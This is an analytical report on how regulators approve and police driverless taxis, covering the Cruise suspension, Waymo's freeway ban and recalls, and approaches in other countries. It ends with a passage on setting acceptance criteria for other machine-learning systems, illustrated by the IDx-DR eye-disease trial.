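Since 1 July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it as a priority because the driving looked dangerous. The section that creates the notices sets no fine, although California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* compares them to tickets. The notices give the DMV a record of dangerous driving that did not end in a crash.

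Emergency officials can also send a company an electronic message marking an area that its cars must leave or avoid. The company must pass the instruction to its fleet within two minutes. The rule sets no deadline for the cars to leave, and a stuck car may be unable to comply. The DMV told California Insider that violations could lead to restrictions or suspension.

#### Reports after approval

Companies must send the DMV their federal crash reports and, every quarter, the miles each car has driven and a list of immobilisations. If a car enters a closed lane and drives out again without a crash, the incident may not appear in any of these. The DMV can demand details of any incident it learns about from other sources, including police or a video a passenger posts online.

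#### Federal recalls

A company that recalls its driverless taxis reports the defect to NHTSA and gives the DMV a copy of the report the same day. It usually sends new software to the cars, which seldom have to go to a garage. It may also stop using them in the conditions that cause the problem. NHTSA does not approve the remedy beforehand, but it can open a recall query later to find out whether the remedy worked.

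### Cruise, October 2023

The DMV was already investigating Cruise before the crash that ended the company's service. On 17 August 2023, a week after the CPUC let Cruise charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, one of its cars collided with a fire engine on an emergency call. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet during the investigation, and Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

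#### The driving fault

On the evening of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing against the signal at Fifth and Market Streets. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to about 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries. The human driver fled.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and had lost track of the woman, although her legs were still in a camera's view. Pulling over makes sense after a scraped door, because a car stopped in traffic is also a hazard. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised that something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

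In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after a collision like this one. A regulator looking only at crashes per mile could not have detected the fault, because the crash count would have been the same if the car had stayed still after the collision.

#### What Cruise told the regulators

Cruise staff met DMV officials on 3 October. According to the DMV, Cruise showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, and the department learned about the dragging from another government agency. The DMV received the full video on 13 October. Cruise said it had played the whole video at the meeting.

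Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm concluded that Cruise staff had tried to play the full video, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. The staff already knew about the dragging but did not mention it. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but did not find that Cruise staff had set out to deceive them.

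#### The suspension and the end of the service

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits with immediate effect. Its main reasons were that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. With those permits suspended, Cruise also lost its permission to charge fares. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless service in every other city, and its chief executive resigned in November.

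| Authority | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| CPUC | June 2024 | $112,500 for withholding information |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000 for a false report to a federal investigation |

Cruise's penalties came to about $2.1 million, a tiny amount compared with the more than $10 billion its owner, General Motors, had spent on it. Losing its permits hurt the company far more. Cruise returned to some roads with safety drivers, but General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

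All three penalties were for what Cruise told the authorities or failed to tell them. The DMV might have suspended the permits for the dragging alone, since it listed the danger as a separate ground. But Cruise had a software fix within about five weeks, and it would have had a much better chance of returning if it had described the dragging on the first day. The DMV relies on companies to describe their own safety cases and incidents, so when a company leaves out something this serious, the DMV cannot easily trust the rest of its application.

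### Waymo on the freeways

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in Los Angeles in November 2025. By the following November, it had stopped this freeway service twice because its cars kept driving into closed lanes.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents, Waymo cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter planned work zones in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area |
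| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it can find and fix the causes |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16–29 June | Waymo installs new software |
| Late July | Waymo resumes freeway rides |
| 1 October – 9 November | Eleven more closed-lane incidents |
| 11 November | The DMV bars driverless Waymos from California's freeways |
| 20 November | Waymo announces two more recalls |

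#### The first repair

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the May incidents to software that sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. No one was hurt, but one passenger, quoted by SFist (2026), wrote that his car had sped past construction trucks with police behind it and that he had expected to die.

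Waymo had already tried a smaller remedy in April, when it restricted freeway driving until it had taken steps to give the cars better information about closures. After the May incidents, it changed the software to recognise work zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. It also gave remote assistants more ways to help.

Waymo reported that it had begun to resume freeway operations on 25 June, while Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the return on 29 July. The company may have driven without public passengers between those dates.

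#### The November restriction

The repair did not solve the problem. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo recorded eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. That is eleven in 40 days, compared with thirteen in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May. The rate per mile could still have fallen if Waymo drove more freeway miles in the autumn, but the company has not published the mileage needed to check.

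Two events prompted the DMV to act. Three Waymos entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, California Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, driving slowly in front of traffic to hold it back. Another Waymo moved onto the shoulder and tried to pass them, and an officer swerved in front of it.

Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates these events to 5 and 6 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, places them in the previous week, which would fit the three incidents Waymo recorded on 9 November.

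The DMV called the freeway service an imminent hazard because the cars had repeatedly entered work zones where people were present, even after the earlier restrictions and repairs. Its order covers paid rides and driverless testing. Waymo can still carry passengers on surface streets and test on freeways with safety drivers.

Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in the rest of the country, although the DMV has no authority there. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

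Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that Waymo announced two recalls on 20 November, one over how its cars handle closed freeway lanes and the other over how they handle intersections where police direct traffic. Both appear to cover its entire driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Waymo had fixed the problem at intersections before it filed the recall. Its only remedy for the closed-lane problem at the end of November was to keep its cars off freeways.

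The DMV's rules, read literally, would have allowed it to suspend every driverless Waymo in California because of an open recall, but the agency chose a much narrower measure.

#### What Waymo must prove

Before freeway rides resume, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV will then decide whether the repair is adequate. It has not published a maximum number of incidents or a timetable. The restriction appears to have still been in force in early December.

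The rule of three gives a rough idea of how much driving this could take. Eleven incidents in 40 days is about 0.28 a day. If the incidents were independent and the amount of freeway driving stayed the same, 11 days without one would be good evidence that the rate had fallen. Showing a tenfold reduction would take about 109 incident-free days, or about three years if Waymo's test cars with safety drivers covered only a tenth as many freeway miles.

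Waymo could shorten this by driving past many work zones on purpose or staging closures on a test track. But several cars sometimes made the same mistake at the same closure, so the incidents were not independent and the real requirement would be higher. The autumn incidents Waymo listed began about two months after passengers returned to the freeways, which is another reason not to rely on a short run without incidents.

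### Failures that crash rates miss

#### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo (2026) told the CPUC that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed. This worked for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests began to arrive much faster than usual and the cars had to wait longer for answers. Some stood still at intersections, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

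Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymos drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops that met the CPUC's definition of a stoppage. A stoppage lasts at least two minutes, and the car cannot proceed without outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of them, so staff or emergency crews had to retrieve a car at most 63 times. Waymo noted that the total includes stops with other causes, such as heavy traffic. It knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved by hand.

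A small shortage of remote assistants can quickly produce long waits. Suppose 40 assistants each answer a request in 30 seconds, so they can handle 80 a minute. If 100 requests arrive every minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait two and a half minutes. A fleet that works well on ordinary days can therefore get stuck when one event affects hundreds of cars at once.

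Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that its cars ask for confirmation less often. Both changes address the cause, but only another large outage would fully test them. The drawback of asking less often is that more cars will cross dark intersections without confirmation.

#### School buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymos stopped correctly but then drove on too early. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release that the company deployed widely in mid-September. The release changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. The software then classified some cars as blocking the bus and moved them to let it pass.

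As with Cruise's attempt to pull over, the software applied a sensible rule in the wrong situation. The feature for keeping out of the way of buses had existed for some time but caused this problem only after an update to another part of the software. California would not have required new DMV approval for such an update.

Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November 2025, about eight weeks after the first known incident, and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions related to the fault.

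NHTSA doubts that the fix was enough. On 6 November 2026 it opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the fix.

This shows that the problem continued, but the fix may still have helped. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, and the query came nearly twelve months after the fix. Even if the fix had cut the monthly number of incidents by 80%, slightly more than half of them would have happened after it. To measure any improvement, NHTSA would need the number of encounters with stopped school buses before and after the fix.

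#### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes this defect, in which cars may slow but not stop for such water on faster roads and could lose control. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

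Waymo acted the same day by changing its maps and weather controls to keep cars away from faster roads when and where floods were more likely. This reduced the risk quickly, but restrictions based on weather can miss a street flooded by a burst water main on a dry day. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the recall in May, and it is unclear whether it has finished.

#### Emergency crews

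By August 2023, San Francisco had recorded more than 50 cases of driverless cars obstructing emergency crews. Few of these would count in a crash rate, although a delay of a few minutes can matter a great deal to someone in a burning building.

California's main response came in July 2026, when the DMV's emergency zones and its 30-second limit for answering calls from emergency crews took effect. If a car has a manual override, police and firefighters must be able to use it, and the company must train them. These measures help crews deal with a car that is in the way, but do less to make the car recognise an emergency.

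Waymo's November 2026 recalls suggest that recognition is still a weakness. Its cars sometimes failed to stay stopped when a police officer told them to. The auditor TÜV SÜD had earlier helped test on a closed course how the cars responded to officers' instructions, but officers in real traffic stand in more places and signal in more ways than a short test can cover.

The June software update had also improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. A traffic break has no cones or signs, which may be why the update did not prevent the incident on Interstate 280.

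### Was the freeway restriction an overreaction?

Waymo described the freeway episodes as "largely isolated incidents" and pointed out that the one on Route 101 caused no collision or injury. Its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on surface streets. Human drivers also crash in work zones, where roughly 900 people a year die in the United States. The DMV published no comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers. If the restriction sends freeway passengers back to human drivers, it could lead to more injuries than it prevents. Other passengers will stay with Waymo and take longer trips on city streets, which have more junctions and pedestrians.

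But Waymo's safety record comes almost entirely from surface streets. California also requires a separate approval for freeways. It would make little sense for the state to demand separate evidence before allowing a company onto freeways, then ignore evidence of failure there because the company's cars do well on other roads.

None of the 24 incidents in spring and autumn involved a collision, but with so few incidents, the rule of three implies that the chance of a collision could still be as high as about 12% per incident.

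Suppose, for illustration, that the restriction moves 10 million freeway miles a year to human drivers, who have 1 injury crash per million miles, while driverless cars have 0.5 outside work zones. The restriction would then cause five extra injury crashes a year. At the autumn rate, driverless cars would enter closed lanes about 100 times a year. If more than 5% of those incidents injured someone, the restriction would prevent more injury crashes than it caused. A rate that high is still possible given the record so far. The people most at risk would be road workers on foot, whose injuries would probably be much worse than those in a typical freeway crash.

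The DMV could have imposed a narrower limit, such as a ban at night, when road crews often close lanes. In April, that would have been a reasonable first step. But by November, Waymo had tried better information about closures and then new software, and its cars were still entering work zones. Waymo also chose to leave freeways in other states, where the DMV has no authority, which makes it harder to call the restriction excessive.

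Recalls can also damage public trust. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* notes that people tend to remember such recalls better than safety statistics. That is a poor reason to ban a service that is safer overall, but a company that plans to enter many new cities has a lot to lose if someone dies in a work zone after two failed repairs.

The case for the restriction would be stronger if the DMV published what proof of a repair it will accept. For example, it could require Waymo's cars to handle a set number of work zones without an incursion, including staged closures that are new to Waymo.

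## How do other governments set the bar?

California requires a driverless taxi company to get approval from two agencies before it can charge a fare. Arizona requires little more than a signed statement from the company. Germany approves the operating area as well as the car. The US federal government checks the vehicle's equipment but has no standard for how well it drives.

### The United States government

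#### Cars with ordinary controls

Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards for equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, and NHTSA investigates when a vehicle appears not to comply. A Waymo with a steering wheel and pedals can meet all of these standards even if its software drives badly.

#### Zoox and the exemption

Several federal standards are written for cars with human drivers. The brake standard, for example, refers to a pedal. A company whose car has no manual controls can argue that the car complies anyway or ask NHTSA for an exemption.

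In 2022 Zoox certified its carriage-style taxi as compliant, and NHTSA opened an inquiry. The two disagreed for about two years before Zoox agreed to seek an exemption, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). In August 2025 NHTSA granted an exemption that let Zoox keep its cars on the road, provided it removed or covered its statements that they met all the standards.

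Zoox needed another exemption to run a commercial service. After a public comment period, NHTSA (2026) exempted the car from parts of eight standards, including those on wipers, mirrors and brakes, from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year but still needs state permission to charge fares.

To qualify for an exemption, the car had to be at least as safe overall as one that meets all the standards. That comparison covers the vehicle, such as whether it stops in as short a distance as a car with a brake pedal. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) quotes NHTSA as saying that there are "no performance requirements" for a driving system that replaces a human. NHTSA added that it could not demand higher safety performance when deciding on an exemption.

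The conditions of the exemption do cover the driving. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a law firm's analysis, lists the main ones:

- Trained remote assistants must be available at all times.
- The cars may not operate in bad weather or carry a child under eight alone.
- Zoox must tell NHTSA about major software and hardware releases.
- It must report disengagements, lane departures and traffic citations every month.
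- NHTSA can order the whole fleet to stop if it finds an imminent danger.

Zoox must also publish maps of its operating areas and keep its remote operators in the United States, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026). NHTSA can widen the permitted operations as the technology improves.

These conditions resemble those of a California permit, but they apply only because the car lacks a steering wheel and other standard equipment. They don't apply to Waymo's conventional cars, which drive far more miles.

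#### Tesla and self-certification

Tesla took the route that Zoox had abandoned and certified that its Cybercabs, two-seat taxis with no steering wheel or pedals, met every applicable federal standard. On 3 September 2026 it put dozens of them on the streets of Austin, according to Associated Press' *Tesla launches steering-wheel-free Cybercabs in Austin* (2026).

NHTSA opened an audit the same day to examine how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards do not apply to the Cybercab (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). This matters because Zoox's exemption limits it to 2,500 vehicles a year, while a self-certified model has no such limit.

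The audit does not itself stop the service, so if it lasts as long as the dispute with Zoox, Tesla could have thousands of Cybercabs on the road before NHTSA reaches a conclusion. Asking for permission first can also be slow. General Motors applied in 2022 to exempt a driverless shuttle for Cruise and withdrew the request after more than two years without a decision, according to Claims Journal's *Musk’s Vow to Make Lots of Robotaxis Conflicts With US Rules* (2024). Such delays give companies a reason to rely on their own reading of the rules instead of asking.

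#### Planned rules and bills

NHTSA is rewriting standards that assume a human driver, including the rule on brake pedals. According to *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, the agency expects that cars like Zoox's may then need no exemption. That would remove an outdated obstacle, but companies would also not have to meet the conditions that come with an exemption.

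A standard for the driving itself could fill this gap. NHTSA is funding a three-year, $5 million project to help develop one, and its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, expects the first standards before the Trump administration ends in January 2029. The timetable looks ambitious, because the project would still have about six months to run by then.

The Office of Management and Budget lists a related plan to assess specific driving skills with "objective, practicable, and repeatable" tests. Any manufacturer could run these tests and certify the result, and every company would face the same minimum. But a fixed test is easier to prepare for than a real street. In some situations, Waymo's cars correctly stopped for school buses but then drove on too early. A test that only checked whether the cars stopped would miss this fault.

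NHTSA wants a single national standard to replace what it calls a patchwork of rules. Under existing law, a state generally cannot enforce a different standard for an aspect of vehicle performance that a federal standard covers. A federal driving standard could therefore displace part of the California DMV's safety review, though courts might have to decide how much.

The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill in the House of Representatives, would require safety cases, restrict state regulation and raise the exemption limit to 90,000 vehicles a year. Another House draft, the BUILD 250 Act, covers commercial vehicles and would require a safety case showing that an automated vehicle is at least as safe as a comparable one with a human driver. This criterion is clearer than California's "unreasonable risk". Baker Donelson reported that work on such legislation appeared to have stalled. Bills that do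 not pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress.

### Arizona and Texas

Arizona's 2021 law requires a company to give the state a plan for dealing with police and fire crews. The company must also state in writing that its cars can obey traffic law, stop safely on their own after a failure, and meet federal standards or have an exemption. A company needs a separate permit to sell rides. Arizona does not set a minimum number of test miles or review a safety case.

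Arizona can still act after an incident. In March 2018, the governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe.

Texas had even lighter rules until recently. Its 2017 law allowed driverless cars that were insured, registered, equipped with a recorder and able to obey traffic law, and it prevented cities from adding their own requirements. Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, has required commercial operators to get authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles since 28 May 2026.

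A company applying in Texas makes much the same statements as in Arizona and submits an emergency response plan. The department can restrict or suspend the authorisation if the cars endanger the public. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) connects the new rules to cases in which driverless taxis blocked emergency crews. In March 2026 a Waymo in Houston tried to drive the wrong way in a carpool lane, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

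The law did not prevent a rapid expansion in its first six months. Tesla maintains its own entries on the state's list of driverless vehicles, and by late November it had listed 1,107 Cybercabs, including 285 on a single day (Hale, 2026, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*). Riders had recorded seeing only 518, so the list may greatly overstate the number in service. In California, a company would have to drive at least 25,000 test miles and get the DMV's approval to add a new model to an existing driverless permit.

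The new law makes it easier for Texas to stop a dangerous service, but gives the state little independent evidence about a service before it starts.

### Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility between two roles, both of which one company can hold. An "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. A licensed operator is responsible for trips with nobody at the wheel, including maintenance and help for stranded passengers.

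The government authorises a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally. Officials will judge this using the safety principles, which are based on careful and competent human driving. The government can later fine the company, or restrict or withdraw its authorisation. Separate inspectors will investigate incidents to find their causes without assigning blame, much as air accident investigators do.

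The Act also makes it a crime to give regulators false safety information or withhold important facts, with heavier penalties if someone dies or suffers serious injury. This addresses the problem in the Cruise case, where staff did not mention that the car had dragged a woman.

In Britain, a driverless taxi service can use a passenger permit, which lasts up to five years. The local taxi licensing authority must consent, so Transport for London can refuse a service in the capital. California has decided not to give its cities that power. The time limit on British permits also forces a periodic review, while a California deployment permit has no expiry date.

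The full system is not yet operating. The government was still consulting on the safety principles in June 2026 and planned to complete the system in the second half of 2027. It brought the passenger permits forward so small pilots could start from spring 2026. Waymo and the British company Wayve have announced plans for London.

### The European Union, Germany and the United Nations

#### Type approval in the EU

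In the European Union, a manufacturer must get approval for a type of vehicle before selling it. The manufacturer submits its safety evidence to a national authority, and independent technical experts audit the evidence and test the vehicle. Other member states then accept that approval of the design.

The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles initially covered only small series (up to 1,500 cars of each type a year). The rules include an indicative fatality figure, but manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria and must defend them to the approval authority. After approval, manufacturers must monitor the vehicles and report safety problems.

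The rules leave each country in control of its own traffic and local transport services. A company with an approved car may therefore still need permission to run a taxi service.

#### Operating areas in Germany

Under Germany's 2021 law, the Federal Motor Transport Authority approves the vehicle, and the authority responsible under state law approves the operating area. The second authority can reject a route for an approved vehicle, for example because the route crosses a tram line that the vehicle cannot handle reliably. A company that wants to charge fares also needs a passenger transport licence.

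Germany requires a qualified person to supervise the vehicle remotely. This supervisor must be able to switch the vehicle off or approve a manoeuvre it proposes. California also requires remote staff, but Germany gives the supervisor a specific legal role.

Germany's procedure has been in place since 2022, well before any company was ready to use it for a large taxi service. Projects such as Volkswagen's in Hamburg have relied mainly on safety drivers.

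#### A common set of rules

A United Nations working party agreed a draft regulation on automated driving systems in January 2026 and sent it to a higher body for a vote in June. The draft would require manufacturers to operate a safety management system, present a safety case, pass tests and monitor their vehicles after release.

The draft has two versions, because countries approve vehicles in different ways. One is for a treaty between countries that use type approval and recognise each other's decisions, such as Britain and the EU's members. The other is for a treaty that also includes countries with self-certification, such as the United States, which would have to write the rules into their own law. A regulation under the type-approval treaty normally takes effect at least six months after countries receive formal notice, so a regulation approved in a June vote could not be in force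 by early December.

### China

Chinese cities issue permits in stages. A company usually starts with a safety driver, then moves that person out of the driver's seat, and finally runs the car with no safety driver on board and supervises it remotely. It may need separate permission to carry passengers and to charge them. Shenzhen has had its own law on automated vehicles since 2022, and Beijing's took effect in April 2025.

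China's national guidance from December 2023 requires at least one remote safety operator for every three driverless taxis. Neither California agency sets such a ratio. At that ratio, the 829 Waymos that drove in the affected area during San Francisco's December 2025 power outage would have needed 277 operators. The rule is easy to check, but it could make a large fleet expensive, and it does not test how well the cars drive.

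A large remote staff also cannot prevent a failure of the system it uses. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped in Wuhan, trapping some passengers, because of what police described as a system failure. In response, the authorities reportedly stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles across China, and it is unclear whether they have fully resumed. The outage may therefore have delayed uninvolved companies in other cities.

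### The procedures side by side

| Government | What the company must do before release | Who can refuse | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal, ordinary controls | Certify that the vehicle's equipment meets the standards | Nobody in advance | No standard for automated driving |
| US federal, exemption | Show that the vehicle is as safe overall as a compliant one | NHTSA | Zoox exempt until July 2028; Tesla has not used this route |
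| Arizona | Make a written statement and submit an emergency plan | The state, for the permit to sell rides | Established paid service |
| Texas | Make similar statements and get authorisation | The state motor vehicle department | Authorisation required since May |
| Britain | Show that the vehicle drives safely and legally, and get an operator's licence | The government, and local authorities for taxi permits | Full system planned for late 2027 |
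| EU | Pass tests and an audit of the safety evidence | A national approval authority | Vehicle approval available |
| Germany | Get approval for the vehicle and the operating area | Federal and state authorities | Law in force, mostly supervised projects |
| Chinese cities | Progress through staged permits | City authorities, within national policy | Paid services, with a reported pause in new permits |

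### What happened under each system

#### Where services opened first

Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public around Phoenix in October 2020. Cruise received California's first permit for paid driverless rides in June 2022, and Baidu received permits in Wuhan and Chongqing that August. Waymo received its permit for paid driverless rides in San Francisco in August 2023.

Light regulation probably helped driverless taxis in Phoenix, but the city's wide streets and dry weather also made the driving easier. California later became home to some of the world's largest services despite its demanding approval procedure, so advance approval can coexist with a large industry. The slower start in Britain and Germany may have as much to do with where the leading companies are based as with the law.

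#### What the public can see

California has made the most local information public. The CPUC publishes applications, protests and the reasons for its decisions, and it asked Waymo for the number of stoppages during the San Francisco outage. Arizona and Texas have no comparable public review before a service starts. Most of what outsiders know about Waymo's safety there comes from NHTSA's crash-reporting order and the mileage Waymo chooses to publish.

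The exemption process is also fairly open. For Zoox, NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on the application and the conditions, then explained its decision in a 14-page notice. The Cybercab entered service without an equivalent public record of why Tesla believes it complies.

#### What regulators did after incidents

California suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in a crash. NHTSA has wider authority but often relies on companies to recall their own vehicles. In July 2026 it told developers to fix what it called "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency crews. San Francisco had complained to state regulators about the same problem roughly three years earlier.

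The warning prompted Zoox to act. Claims Journal reports that the company then recalled all 105 of its vehicles because they might fail to detect heavy smoke, particularly at emergencies.

Enforcement in one place can also affect service elsewhere. After California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026, the company stopped driverless freeway trips in other states too.

### Approval first, or correction afterwards?

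Supporters of advance approval can point out that other road users never agreed to a trial and that compensation cannot undo a death. A company also knows much more about its cars' faults than anyone else, and a review can force it to disclose them before they hurt someone. Even a small team of examiners might notice that a company has never tested its cars near fire engines.

Supporters of correcting faults after approval argue that reviewers cannot foresee the faults that matter. California had approved Cruise before one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and had approved Waymo for freeways before its cars entered work zones. The school bus fault came from a later software release, which a one-time review could not have examined. Delay also does harm if the service would be safer than the human drivers it replaces.

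When a government relies on liability instead of advance approval, lawsuits and insurance premiums give companies a financial reason to be careful. But a blocked ambulance may leave no clear claim for damages, and an injured person may need expensive experts to prove a software defect. A new company could also go bankrupt before it paid. Britain reduces the problem of proof with a 2018 law that generally makes the insurer pay the victim first and then recover the money from whoever was responsible. That law works alongside authorisation, so a government can use both liability and advance approval.

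#### How quickly can a regulator find a bad service?

Suppose a new service would drive 20 million miles a year in a place where human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles. A good service would have 2, and a bad one 8.

During a six-month review of a good service, 20 injury crashes happen that the service would have prevented. Without a review, a bad service that a regulator stops after three months causes 20 more injury crashes than human drivers would. Even if the review caught every bad service, it would reduce injury crashes overall only if more than half of all applicants were bad.

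If the bad service ran for two years before anyone stopped it, it would cause 160 extra crashes. The review would then be worthwhile if more than one applicant in nine were bad.

Three months is a realistic target in this example if the company reports its injury crashes and miles every month. The bad service would have about 40 injury crashes in that time, compared with 20 for human drivers over the same distance. A regulator without mileage figures could not make that comparison. Removing advance approval therefore makes more sense where companies must report promptly and an agency can stop them quickly.

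A review also doesn't have to take six months. CPUC staff approved two of Waymo's expansions in less than two months each, and a regulator can examine documents while a company is still testing. But a quick review will miss some bad services, and neither approach will quickly find a fault that kills one person every 100 million miles.

#### What the record cannot settle

The crash figures do not show which kind of state regulation works better, because the ranking of cities depends on the benchmark. Of the four cities compared earlier, San Francisco has the largest reduction in injury crashes against Waymo's own benchmarks but the smallest against the IIHS rates.

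Better benchmarks would not solve the problem, because Waymo develops its cars for all these places together. If California's review led Waymo to fix a fault, passengers in Phoenix would benefit too. Early driving in Phoenix may have made the cars safer by the time they reached San Francisco. Waymo has also had far too few crashes involving serious injury or death for a useful comparison between states.

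Tesla could provide a more useful comparison, since it has launched the Cybercab in Texas without the evidence California would require. Researchers would need its driverless mileage and full crash descriptions, broken down by city. Even then, they would be comparing Tesla's technology with Waymo's as well as one state's rules with another's. A stronger test would require several companies to operate both in states that demand such evidence and in states that don't, and to publish the same data in each.

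## Can the same method set the bar for other machine-learning systems?

Many machine-learning systems besides driverless taxis will sometimes make harmful errors, however well engineers build them. The method for judging a taxi has seven steps, and all of them could apply to other systems:

1. Fix the use and its limits. State who will use the system, for what task and in which conditions.
2. Name the realistic alternative, which is what people would get if the system did not exist.
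3. Price the errors. Decide how much worse one kind of error is than another, and whether any group needs separate protection.
4. Set the acceptance criterion before testing, including the result that would block release.
5. Gather evidence in stages, from simulation or old records to supervised use and then a small release.
6. Monitor the system in use, and count how often people use it as well as how often it fails.
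7. Re-approve changes that could make the earlier evidence out of date.

California's DMV covers the first step thoroughly but largely omits the fourth. Medical regulators have more experience of setting the criterion first.

### A test for diabetic eye disease

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy. This disease damages the eye's blood vessels and can cause blindness. IDx-DR was the first AI system that the FDA allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the images.

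*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind that decision. The software's maker, IDx, paid for the trial, and the FDA advised on its goals and statistics. In 2017, ten primary care practices enrolled 900 adults who had diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. An outside contractor locked the software before the trial and kept the results from IDx until the end.

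Professional photographers then took more detailed images of the same patients. Expert readers who did not know the software's answers used these images to decide who had more than mild disease. The trial's two main measures were sensitivity, the share of patients with more than mild disease whom the software flagged, and specificity, the share of the others whom it correctly cleared.

| | Goal | Result | 95% interval | What the trial had to rule out |
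|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% | Below 75% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% | Below 77.5% |

The trial clearly met its goal for specificity. The evidence on sensitivity is weaker, because the interval extends below 85%. The formal test required IDx only to rule out a sensitivity below 75%, so a device with a true sensitivity of 82% would have had a better than even chance of passing. A regulator that sets a minimum should therefore say whether the measured result or the lower end of its interval has to meet that minimum.

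The main results cover 819 patients, 198 of them ill. Another 73 completed the procedures but lacked either an expert grading or a usable result from the software. If every missing expert grading had contradicted the software, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

An almost identical version had a sensitivity of 97% on laboratory images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the lower figure in the trial partly to newly trained staff taking the pictures and partly to stricter criteria for who was ill. A regulator that relied on the laboratory figure would have expected the device to miss 3% of cases, but it missed about 13% in the clinics.

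#### The limits on its use

The FDA authorised the software only for a narrow use. Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces the agency's decision summary, which includes these limits:

- The patient must be an adult with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy.
- The clinic must use one particular camera, the Topcon NW400.
- The result says nothing about other eye diseases, so patients still need checks for glaucoma.
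- If the software gives no result, the clinic must retest the patient at once or refer them to an eye specialist.

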